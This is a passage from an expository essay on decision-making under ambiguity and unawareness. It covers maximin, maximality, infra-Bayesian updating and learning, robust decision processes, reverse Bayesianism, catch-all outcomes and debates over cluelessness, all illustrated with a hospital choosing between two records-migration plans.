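*Maximin* compares the plans by their lower expected values, the smallest they have under any distribution in the set. It chooses Plan B, whose lower expected value is 6.6, compared with 2 for the other plan.

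*Maximality* ranks one plan above another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. If the two failure probabilities can vary independently, plan A is better when $p$ is 0.02 and $q$ is 0.05, and plan B is better whenever $p$ is 0.2. Maximality therefore ranks neither plan above the other, and the hospital has to choose on other grounds or collect more evidence.

The formulas give the values of $p$ that would settle the choice. If a trial conversion established that $p$ was above 0.085, plan A could never reach 6.6, so plan B would be better throughout. If it established that $p$ was below 0.057, plan A would always be worth more than 7.72, so it would be better throughout.

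Whether the probabilities are assumed to vary independently affects which plans can be rejected. Suppose plan C is plan B plus weekly progress reports, which lower its expected value by 0.5 and change nothing else. Plan C's expected value ranges from 6.1 to 7.22, which overlaps with plan B's range. But both plans share the same $q$, so plan B is better by 0.5 under every distribution, and maximality rejects plan C. An evaluator that stored only a separate range for each plan could not reject plan C, because the ranges overlap.

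The case for maximin is strongest when somebody else can respond to the agent's choice. Gelb describes a bet on one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with a 1/2 probability of "yes". A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. An opponent called Omega, who is good at predicting both the right answers and the bettor's answers, picks which question to ask. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his bets have no effect on the right answers, thinks the odds are in his favor and accepts. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time Omega can ask one that he gets wrong. His average result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of about 48 cents per bet.

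An agent using maximin can leave open how Omega picks questions. Every bet then has a negative lower expected value, while refusing has a value of 0, so the agent refuses. Gelb argues that Bob can escape the problem only by supposing that his bets somehow influence the answers. A software supplier that sets its support prices after learning the hospital's plan is a milder version of Omega.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

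Credal sets cause trouble when evidence arrives partway through a plan. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, give an example in which this makes an agent lose sight of its own best plan. (The names are those under which the mathematician Alexander Appel and Kosoy posted their work in 2020.)

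An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". The agent is playing one of two games, Copy or Reverse Heads, and has no probability for which one it is playing.

| Coin | Agent says | Reward in Copy | Reward in Reverse Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Heads | "heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | "tails" | 0 | 1 |

If the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails". It also has to plan what to say if the coin shows heads. If it plans to say "heads", the whole plan has an expected reward of 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. If it plans to say "tails", the expected reward is 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. Unless the agent can randomize, the maximin plan is therefore to say "tails" whatever the coin shows, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5.

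Now the coin shows heads. This was equally likely in both games, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent just as uncertain about the game as before. Either answer earns 1 in one game and 0 in the other, so both have a lower expected value of 0, and the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan. The update discarded the reward from the tails branch, which contributed 0.5 to the plan's value in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

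*Infra-Bayesianism*, the theory that Kosoy and Appel developed, keeps track of that contribution. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of *affine measures*. Each affine measure consists of a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and it values a plan with reward $f$ at

$$\lambda\, E_\mu[f] + b$$

where $E_\mu[f]$ is the expected reward under $\mu$. Before any evidence arrives, one can set $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$, so this is just the ordinary expected value. The hypothesis as a whole values the plan at the lowest number that any of its members gives.

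When the agent observes something, it multiplies each member's scale by the probability that $\mu$ gave to the observation. It increases the offset by $\lambda$ times the expected reward from the branches that the observation has ruled out, assuming that it would have followed its plan there. It also updates $\mu$ by Bayes' rule.

In the example, both scales become 0.5, and the offset becomes 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse Heads. Saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in Copy and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. These are the same numbers the agent had when it made the plan, so it still says "tails".

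A final step shifts and rescales all the values so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't change the ranking of the options. If the hypothesis contains only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option and the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

This consistency depends on the offset, and to calculate it the evaluator needs a value for branches that never happened. That value must account for what the agent would have done in them. The evaluator could use coarse values of the Jeffrey–Bolker kind, but any mistakes in them would affect its later choices.

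An infra-Bayesian agent can also have a prior over several hypotheses. As Kosoy explained to Filan, it finds the lowest expected value a plan could have under each hypothesis, then averages these values, weighted by the prior. The agent can therefore use ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and assume the worst case only about what each hypothesis leaves open.

### Plans with many steps

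The standard model of a plan with many steps is a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. A *robust* decision process replaces those probabilities with a credal set. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* illustrates this with conservationists who decide each year whether to protect a population of Sumatran tigers from poachers. If they do nothing, the probability that the population dies out that year depends on how well its habitats are connected, which is hard to measure. That probability is 0.2 at 25% connectivity and 0.08 at 50%, so the model uses the interval from 0.08 to 0.2. Over three years without protection, the probability of survival is between 0.8³ (about 0.51) and 0.92³ (about 0.78).

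To find the best plan for a fixed number of steps, a planner works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it finds the distribution in the credal set that gives the worst expected result. In each state, it then chooses the action whose worst result is best. This is the same as playing against an opponent, often called nature, that picks a distribution after seeing the action. The calculation is efficient if each credal set has a manageable number of corners, as an interval does.

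Robust processes can also simplify a model that has too many states. Suppose plan A fails with probability 0.02 if the hospital's data are clean and 0.2 if they have hidden faults. The evaluator can merge the two states into one, "the data look fine", and let its failure probability be anything from 0.02 to 0.2. Any guarantee calculated in the merged model also holds in the detailed one, so plan A is worth at least 2 whatever the state of the data. Merging the states by averaging would require knowing how common hidden faults are. Using the interval avoids this but gives a weaker guarantee.

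### What an agent can learn from repeated choices

An agent that makes similar choices many times can learn which of its partial models are true. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies how well such an agent can do. In each round, the agent chooses an action, which may be a whole plan for an episode, and receives a reward. Each of its models assigns every action a credal set over results. A model is true if the actual probabilities always lie within its sets, though they can vary from round to round and depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a robot might use precise probabilities for its own movements and the objects it handles, but wide sets for the behavior of people around it.

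They measure performance by *regret*, the amount by which the agent falls short of what a true model guarantees. If $v(M)$ is the best lower expected value that any action has under model $M$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$T \times v(M) - \text{expected total reward}$$

for whatever behavior of nature makes this largest. A class of models is learnable if some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times $T^p$ with $p$ less than 1, for every model in the class. The average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero. Several models can be true at once, such as "this action earns at least 0.5" and "this action earns at least 0.7", and the agent's average reward eventually matches or exceeds the highest guarantee among them.

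Appel and Kosoy prove that an agent can learn a class of models if two conditions hold. First, as the agent gets better at telling models apart, the most it can lose against models it can barely distinguish from its current estimate must shrink at least as fast as some power of the remaining difference between them. Second, some estimation method must have a total error that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For a finite class, they construct such a method, which works like a prediction market in which every model is a bettor. They also prove that no algorithm can learn the class if the loss in the first condition shrinks more slowly than any power.

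For robust decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, their bound on the regret after $T$ episodes is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$$

The best earlier bound grew with $T^{2/3}$. Even under the new one, with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and with the guaranteed value of an episode at most 1, the bound on the average shortfall falls to 0.1 only after about 40 million episodes. An agent may learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but the hospital will move its records only once, so the agent can't learn from repeated attempts.

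*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* notes that the method behind the earlier, weaker bound is efficient, but that nobody knows whether an efficient method can achieve regret that grows with $\sqrt{T}$. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against a guarantee, a less demanding standard than the best plan in hindsight, because in some robust decision processes regret relative to the best plan in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

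*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a 2023 technical post, called the general guarantees then available "pretty weak" but said the theory might be progress. The 2025 results are a considerable improvement for agents that repeat a task many times, but they help little with a choice made only once.

### A working agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first infra-Bayesian agent that learns from rewards. Their program stores only the corners of each set of affine measures, because no other member can affect the lowest value. As a check, they gave the agent a single affine measure and ran it on four *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. It made the same choices as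 a Bayesian agent.

In another task, the first arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payout rate of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one of the four combinations of lowest and highest probabilities, and one combination (0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second) favors the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. So this task shows that the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to pick a prior, but not that it does better than a Bayesian agent with a sensible prior.

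The researchers also tested the agent on *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor has already responded to what it expects the agent to do. A transparent box contains 1, and an opaque box contains 10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the opaque box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11 - 10\alpha$, so taking only the opaque box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy, but they had given it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

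The trap task is more informative. One arm pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm paid more, but assigned no probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents it was compared with did assign one. The greedy ones always chose the arm with the highest expected value, while those using *Thompson sampling* picked a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acted as if it were true.

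| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
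| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior when most worlds were risky, and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so this is equivalent to 99 such choices. The agent learned which arm gave more reward but then avoided it because it might be a trap.

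Both Bayesian priors in this experiment were extreme. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a probability of 0.5 would probably have been careful too, because a catastrophe loses far more than the better arm can gain. The program also handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems with finitely many outcomes. The problems must be stateless, meaning that an action doesn't change the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. The program can therefore compare plans A and B as two arms, but it can't yet evaluate a migration step by step.

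### Is the worst case too cautious?

The trap task gives some support to the usual objection to maximin, that it sacrifices too much to avoid unlikely harms. In the hospital example, caution sacrifices nothing, because plan B also has the higher expected value at the middle of both ranges, 7.16 to 5.6. But suppose the range for plan A were 0.02 to 0.09. At the middle of that range, plan A would be worth 7.8, more than plan B, but maximin would still choose plan B because plan A's lower expected value would be 6.4. If the range ended at 0.08, plan A's lower expected value would be 6.8 and maximin would choose plan A. The hospital can't tell from a few past migrations whether the range should end at 0.08 or 0.09.

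Very wide ranges make the problem worse. If each plan's probability of failure could be anywhere from 0 to 1, maximin compares only the values of failure, −30 and −20, and picks the plan whose failure does less harm, regardless of how likely either plan is to fail.

Defenders reply that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. A hypothesis can include well-supported knowledge, such as a limit on how often servers fail, and the worst case must then be consistent with it. The prior also limits the influence of extreme hypotheses. In a discussion of Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, a reader asked about a meteor that might kill the agent at any moment. If the agent gives a probability of 0.05 to a hypothesis under which anything might happen, the worst case under that hypothesis is death whatever the agent does. This lowers the value of every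 plan by the same amount, so the ranking of plans depends on the other hypotheses.

The reader objected that some actions, such as saying a tearful goodbye, would still be worth something if the meteor were coming. The reply was that these differences are small and count for only 5% of the total, so they matter only when the action sacrifices very little if no meteor is coming. But this reply requires a probability for the meteor hypothesis. If that probability were left completely open, the worst case would always include the meteor, and the agent would spend much of its time on goodbyes.

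The same reply helps with the width of the hospital's range, but it brings back part of the original problem. Suppose the evaluator uses two hypotheses about plan A, a narrow one with failure probabilities from 0.02 to 0.06 and a wide one from 0.02 to 0.2. Plan A's lowest expected value is 7.6 under the narrow hypothesis and 2 under the wide one. If the narrow hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.9, plan A is worth 0.9 × 7.6 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.04 and beats plan B's 6.6. If the prior is 0.8, plan A is worth 6.48 and loses. The ranking switches at a prior of about 0.82, so an evaluator that had no grounds for choosing an exact probability of failure now has to decide how probable the narrow hypothesis is.

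## Possibilities nobody has thought of

The hospital's list has two outcomes for each plan, success and failure. If nobody has thought of a ransomware attack, assigning a range of probabilities to those outcomes does not account for it.

### Unawareness is not a kind of uncertainty

An evaluator that is unsure whether the hospital's data are clean can assign a probability to their being clean or not, work out what each case would mean for each plan, and run a test, but it can't do any of this for ransomware if it hasn't thought of ransomware. Steele and Stefánsson define an agent as aware of a possibility if, at the time, it could factor that possibility into its decision without more evidence or reflection. By this standard, a security expert who forgets about ransomware during the planning meeting is unaware of it.

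Being unaware of a possibility also differs from giving it a probability of zero. An evaluator that gives ransomware a probability of 0 has considered it and ruled it out, and Bayes' rule can never raise that probability. If the evaluator has overlooked ransomware, it has not assigned it any probability, and may judge it quite likely as soon as a colleague mentions it.

The usual models of belief have trouble with this difference because they treat a proposition as the set of states in which it is true. "Ransomware gets in or it doesn't" and "the migration succeeds or it doesn't" are both true in every state, so in these models they are the same proposition. An agent that believes the second therefore believes the first, even if it has never heard of ransomware.

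The economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that the trouble goes deeper. They proposed three conditions for an agent that is unaware of something, E:

- It doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
- It never knows that it is unaware of E.
- It is also unaware of its own unawareness of E.

Let U stand for "the agent is unaware of E", and suppose U is true. By the third condition, the agent is unaware of U. By the first, applied to U, it doesn't know that it doesn't know U. But by the second condition, "the agent doesn't know U" is true in every state. In a standard model an agent knows whatever is true in every state, so it does know that it doesn't know U. This is a contradiction, so the agent can't be unaware of anything.

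*Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott, 2018) defends a model of belief and awareness against this result. A common way to avoid the result is to keep separate records of which propositions an agent can entertain and which states it considers possible. The evaluator then has both its probabilities and its list of propositions to revise.

### When a new possibility turns up

Suppose a nurse mentions ransomware. Its probability has to come from plan A's success and failure. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation, *reverse Bayesianism*. For any two possibilities X and Y that were already on the list,

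$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(X)}{P_{\text{new}}(Y)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(X)}{P_{\text{old}}(Y)}$$

If the evaluator assigns the ransomware case a probability of 0.05, the probability of success becomes 0.855 and that of failure 0.095, still in the ratio of 9 to 1. Ordinary Bayesian updating removes the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out and keeps the ratios among the rest. Karni and Vierø's rule does the reverse, adding a possibility and keeping the ratios among the old ones. If an audit later ruled out ransomware, the probability of success would return to 0.855 / 0.95 = 0.90, its value before the nurse spoke.

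The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. It can also go wrong, because a new possibility may change what the old evidence shows. Suppose plan A succeeds exactly when the data are clean. The evaluator first gave clean data a probability of 0.6, and then a trial conversion logged no errors. Clean data would always give this result, but faulty data would give it only one time in six. The odds of clean data therefore rose from 0.6 to 0.4 up to 0.6 to 0.067, or 9 to 1, which gives the evaluator's probability of 0.90.

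A technician now points out that the error log may have been switched off, which nobody had considered, and puts the chance at 0.2. The probability of an empty log if the data are faulty is then 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.2 = 1/3. The odds of clean data drop to 0.6 : 0.133, or 4.5 to 1, and plan A's expected value falls from 6 to about 2.7.

A defender of the rule can correctly answer that the old possibilities were really "clean data with the log on" and "faulty data with the log on", and that the odds between those two are still 9 to 1. But nobody could have described them that way before thinking of the log, and the hospital needs the odds of clean data whether or not the log was on.

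Steele and Stefánsson also reject the rule as a general requirement. In one of their counterexamples, a filmgoer wonders whether a foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and then considers for the first time whether its language is easy or difficult. The cinema has probably chosen a film with easy language, which the filmgoer associates with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more probable relative to a comedy. A weaker rule is easier to defend. It keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities when the new one has no bearing on how they compare. But the evaluator has to judge each time whether it does, so the weaker rule can't be applied mechanically.

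Nobody can predict what they will become aware of. Steele and Stefánsson argue that agents can still predict that their awareness will grow, and can learn which situations make this likely. For example, even proponents of solar radiation management, a technique that could reduce climate change, admit that scientists cannot yet predict its global consequences, so they have reason to expect surprises. Surprises can also be good. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people saw importing coal as a viable alternative. Nobody considered the effect on the climate, which also favored hydropower.

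### Searching for what is missing

An agent that expects gaps in its list can search for what is missing. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) works out when such a search is worthwhile. Its agent acts in a Markov decision process but is at first aware of only some of the states and actions. The agent can discover a new state by landing in it, but it can't try an action it hasn't thought of. The model therefore includes an *explore* action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. For the hospital, exploring could mean holding another planning meeting, where somebody might think of a better way to move the records.

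Suppose one action remains undiscovered, and let $D(t)$ be the probability that attempt number $t$ reveals it when all the earlier attempts have failed. The probability that it is still undiscovered after $T$ attempts is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - D(t)\bigr)$$

Halpern and colleagues proved that an agent can learn to act near-optimally if the sum of the $D(t)$ over an endless search is infinite. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is sure to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee that the agent will learn to do so.

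In their example of failure, the chance of finding the missing action on attempt $t$ is $D(t) = 1/(t+1)^2$, which gives 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of still missing it after $T$ attempts is the product of the $1 - D(t)$ terms, $(T+2)/(2(T+1))$. This is 0.75 after one attempt and about 0.55 after ten, and it never falls to 0.5. However many attempts the agent makes, it is more likely than not to have found nothing, even though it knows that exactly one action is missing and how much that action would earn. If $D(t)$ shrinks more slowly, as $1/(t+1)$, the product is $1/(T+1)$, and the chance of still missing the action after 99 attempts is only 1%.

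Even when the discovery probabilities have an infinite sum, that sum can grow too slowly to be useful. Halpern and colleagues' algorithm, URMAX, explores each state until the probabilities add up to $\ln(4N/\delta)$, where $N$ is the largest possible number of states and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. With one state and $\delta = 0.05$, the target is about 4.4. A constant chance of 0.01 per attempt reaches it in 439 attempts. If the sum over $T$ attempts grows as $\ln T$, 80 attempts are enough. If it grows as $\ln(\ln T + 1)$, the agent needs about 2 × 10³⁴ attempts. They also proved a lower bound that essentially matches, so no other algorithm could make the last case practical.

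A constant chance is realistic when the agent tests options at random from a finite space that it understands, such as the control settings of a helicopter. A hospital has no such space, and it doesn't know its own $D(t)$, which the algorithm takes as given. More planning meetings may still be worthwhile, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that enough of them would find the best plan. The model includes a penalty for fruitless exploring, such as lost time, but exploring reveals only new actions. The agent discovers new states by entering them, so the hospital would discover the ransomware route by suffering an attack.

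### The catch-all

The *catch-all* is an extra entry, "something not on this list", that makes any list exhaustive. Suppose each of the hospital's plans has a 0.05 probability of an unlisted outcome, and the evaluator reduces the probabilities of success and failure proportionally to make room for it. The evaluator knows only that the unlisted outcome's value $u$ lies between −100 and 20. Plan A has an expected value of 0.95 × 6 + 0.05$u$, and plan B has an expected value of 0.95 × 7.16 + 0.05$u$.

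| Plan | Unlisted outcome worth −100 | Unlisted outcome worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A: one weekend | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| B: ward by ward | 1.8 | 7.8 |

If $u$ is the same for both plans, it cancels, and plan B is better by about 1.1 however good or bad the surprise is. If $u$ can differ between the plans, either could be better. Plan A could be worth 6.7 and plan B 1.8, or plan B could be ahead by an even larger margin.

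Plan A overtakes plan B only if its unlisted outcomes are worth at least 22 more than plan B's, because 0.05 × 22 = 1.1. The evaluator can compare the plans without knowing how bad the surprises are, as long as it has some reason to think they are about equally bad under both. It can look for that reason in the features the plans share. For example, an attack on the hospital's outer network would probably do similar harm under either plan. Other problems would affect only one plan, such as those that arise only from running two systems side by side for months (plan B) or from retraining every ward on the same day (plan A).

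The ranking also depends on how likely a surprise is under each plan. If the unlisted outcome is worth −100 under both plans and plan A's probability of a surprise stays at 0.05, plan B loses its lead once its own probability exceeds about 0.06. An argument that plan B gives surprises more time to happen could therefore reverse the ranking, even if nobody knows what those surprises would be.

The catch-all also supplies probability to assign to new possibilities. When the nurse mentions ransomware, the evaluator can move 0.02 from the catch-all to ransomware without changing the probabilities of success and failure. The remaining 0.03 may be too low, though, because a list that left out something as familiar as ransomware may have left out other possibilities too.

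### Comparing plans under every way of filling in the details

Coarse entries and missing entries cause similar difficulties, and DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, treats them together. DiGiovanni's method, *unawareness-inclusive expected value*, dates from a series of posts in 2025 and has four steps:

1. List the coarse hypotheses, such as "the migration fails", and add the catch-all.
2. Replace each one with several more specific versions, called *fine-grainings*. They are rough sketches and still fall far short of complete worlds.
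3. Give each fine-graining a precise value, but use a set of probability distributions over them instead of a single distribution.
4. Calculate each plan's expected value under every distribution in the set.

If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions and $w$ stands for a fine-graining, the result for a plan is a set of numbers:

$$\Bigl\{ \sum_{w} P(w \mid \text{plan})\, V(w) \;:\; P \in \mathcal{P} \Bigr\}$$

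DiGiovanni then ranks the plans by maximality. If the distributions disagree, the plans are incomparable.

In the hospital example, the earlier split of "the migration fails" gives two fine-grainings: failures caught within a day, worth −15, and all other failures, worth −90. This calculation leaves out the catch-all for now. If between 5% and 40% of plan A's failures are not caught within a day, and between 0% and 20% of plan B's, plan A's expected value ranges from 4.5 to about 7.1, and plan B's from about 6.9 to 7.3. If the two shares can vary independently, the plans are incomparable, because plan A comes out ahead when its share is 5% and plan B's is 20%.

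But the old system keeps running under plan B and gives staff something to check against, so the evaluator may be confident that plan B's share is never higher than plan A's. With the coarse entry refined, this is enough to make plan B better under every remaining distribution, though its lead is only 0.07 in the least favorable case. Once the evaluator restores the catch-all, with its probability of 0.05, plan A overtakes plan B in the least favorable case if plan A's unlisted outcomes are worth only about 1.4 more than plan B's.

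Incomparable plans differ from tied plans, because a small improvement to either of two tied plans would settle the choice. With the original values for failure and a catch-all that can differ between plans, plan B's lead ranges from −4.9 to 7.1. Improving plan A by 1 shifts the range to −5.9 to 6.1, and the plans are still incomparable.

### Are plans incomparable when every effect counts?

DiGiovanni developed the method for a much larger question than moving records, which is whether *impartial altruism* can guide our choices. Impartial altruism counts effects on everyone, however far away in space or time. The argument has three premises. First, to prefer one action on these grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. Second, a person whose understanding is coarse enough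 has no such reason either way. Third, everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any action is that coarse. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds alone. Honesty, compassion and other values can still guide the choice.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reject the distinction this depends on. In their view, unawareness poses no more of a problem for expected value than ordinary uncertainty does, since in both cases people lack information and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni replies that under uncertainty one can at least specify the outcomes being traded off. The catch-all partly supports this reply, because an evaluator can assign a value to "something not on this list" but has little basis for choosing −40 over −10.

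Another common answer is that unknown effects should cancel in expectation, because nobody knows whether they will be good or bad. In the hospital example, both plans' unlisted outcomes would then have the same expected value, and plan B would be better by 1.1. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing the direction of the effects is different from having evidence that they balance perfectly. Discovering a new way a plan could do harm should change expectations about what remains undiscovered, and it would be a coincidence if the effects still balanced.

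In the discussion below DiGiovanni's post, Robi Rahman replied that this would be good news, because if a discovery shows which way the estimates are biased, one can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions, so its overall effect is ambiguous rather than zero. DiGiovanni's argument is stronger in cases of pure ignorance. But there can be better reasons than ignorance to expect effects to cancel. An attack through the outer network harms the hospital by the same route under both plans, which is a positive reason to expect similar effects.

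Other critics trust best guesses. Lewis cites the record of geopolitical forecasters to argue that intuitions about which action is better are at least slightly more accurate than chance, which is enough to choose by. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence that such intuitions track total consequences, and that the considerations people think of are a biased sample because people tend to think of what interests them. The forecasting record is some evidence for intuition, but DiGiovanni sees no principled way to weigh it against these doubts, and a further guess about how to weigh them would face the same problem.

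Thorstad and Mogensen suggest using heuristics instead of estimating expected values. The hospital might follow the rule "change one thing at a time", which favors plan B. DiGiovanni answers that a heuristic justifies a choice only if there is reason to think it tracks good consequences. There may be plenty of evidence that gradual change works for hospital computer systems, but there is hardly any that it has good effects on the distant future.

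In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to find the most effective ways of helping others, held a competition for critiques of the argument. It drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The winner, Elliott Thornley, used DiGiovanni's rule for comparing plans to attack the conclusion. Suppose the set contains two distributions. Plan X is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, plan Y is worth 0 and 10, and plan Z is worth 4 under both. Any two of these plans are incomparable. But tossing a coin to choose between X and Y is worth 5 under both distributions, which is better than Z, so at least one preference is justified.

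Thornley then recommends plans that are uniquely best under at least one distribution, here X or Y. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, thought this was very weak support, because such a plan can look terrible under another distribution. For example, plan X is worth 0 under the second distribution, where the rejected plan Z is worth 4. It is also hard to tell in practice which plans the argument excludes. In the comments on *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley gave up one proposed test for identifying them because of a counterexample.

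Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that a single dissenting distribution can block a preference under maximality, and proposed degrees of justification instead. One version divides the difference between the midpoints of the two plans' ranges of expected values by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. With the catch-all table above, the midpoints are 3.7 and 4.8 and each half-width is 3, so plan B is ahead by 1.1 / 6, or about 0.18. Plans whose ranges don't overlap would differ by more than 1.

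This gives the hospital an answer when maximality gives none, but the answer depends on the ends of the ranges, which are the least certain numbers in the calculation. If plan B's worst surprise were −150 instead of −100, its midpoint would fall to about 3.6 and plan A would rank higher. The measure also ignores what the plans share, so it gives 0.18 even when the unlisted value is the same for both and plan B is certainly better. Clifton suggested using the midpoint of the differences between plans, which would fix this, but noted that the resulting preferences can be cyclic. DiGiovanni doubts that degrees help with the original question, because very coarse understanding would make the degree just as vague.

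The other second-placed essay, written under the name Impartial Partially, defended a form of *bracketing*, which bases decisions only on the consequences that people can assess. An evaluator would ask which plan is better for each affected person, leave out everyone for whom there is no answer, and decide based on the rest. At the hospital, patients with serious allergies have a clear interest in plan B, and the unlisted effects on strangers would be left out. The difficulty is deciding how to group effects, and DiGiovanni thinks the ways of dividing them into assessable and unassessable ones are arbitrary. Dividing them by person avoids some of that arbitrariness, but DiGiovanni expects it to give little guidance about the far future, since a donation to fight malaria seems good for some future people and bad for others.

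The three judges said these essays had not significantly changed their minds, but DiGiovanni was one of them, so this is weak evidence about the argument itself. The replies do show how much the conclusion depends on the rule for comparing plans. A reader can accept that everyone's understanding is very coarse and still reject the conclusion by replacing maximality with another rule.

An evaluator that accepts the conclusion must still decide what to do with incomparable plans. *The learning trap* (2026), which reports simulations of such agents, points out that if a plan is incomparable with the status quo, the status quo isn't better either, though people tend to treat incomparability as a reason to do nothing. In the simulations, agents that always did nothing in such cases achieved nothing, while others matched an ideal Bayesian in environments that gave them feedback. This is a good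 objection to habitual inaction, but agents that never received feedback about total consequences would have nothing to learn from.

### Why local goals may escape

The same argument might seem to forbid the hospital's managers to choose between plans A and B. Ngo raises a general form of this objection, that people never have complete models of ordinary decisions either, yet nobody concludes that they are clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that unawareness comes in degrees, and that two options become incomparable only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Options for achieving a local goal can remain comparable if people understand the mechanisms that produce the relevant consequences and have a record of success in similar cases.

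A further objection is that people's models leave out whatever they are unaware of, so even a good model of record systems cannot show that the hospital has missed little. Past successful migrations are better evidence here, because their results include the effects of surprises that nobody had modelled. They help only if the next migration resembles them, but all learning from experience has this limit.

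Such a record could settle the choice by supporting a lower probability for the catch-all. If the probability of an unlisted outcome is 0.05, plan A is better if its unlisted outcomes are worth 22 more than plan B's. If past migrations supported a probability of 0.01 instead, the difference would have to be about 115, almost the full range from −100 to 20. Below about 0.0096, plan B is better wherever the two plans' unlisted values fall in that range, so the hospital can choose it without knowing more about the outcomes it has missed.

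In *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), Ben West suggests instead that people who miss a consideration often already know the relevant facts but haven't done the computation that combines them. This fits the hospital, where everybody had heard of ransomware, and it suggests that more thinking would help. It fits less well when people lack the concept altogether, as the early industrialists did with the greenhouse effect.

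Many plans have effects broader than a migration of one hospital's records but narrower than the whole future. In *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), Jim Buhler proposes starting from an idealized choice about a button and a certain catastrophe, then adding uncertainties and ways to backfire one at a time to see where a justified preference becomes arbitrary. In the hospital example, the result depends heavily on the width of the range of values for unlisted outcomes. The limits of −100 and 20 are plausible only because the evaluator counts effects on one hospital and its patients. If it counted effects on everyone and the range became 10,000 times as wide, the probability of an unlisted outcome would have to be below about one in a million for plan B to be better across the whole range, and no record of past migrations could establish a probability that low.

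## Keeping options open against unforeseen outcomes

An evaluator who can't list everything that might go wrong with a plan can still give it credit for the options it leaves open. For example, if a plan to replace a hospital's record system keeps the old one running, staff can go back to it whatever goes wrong.

### Menus of later choices

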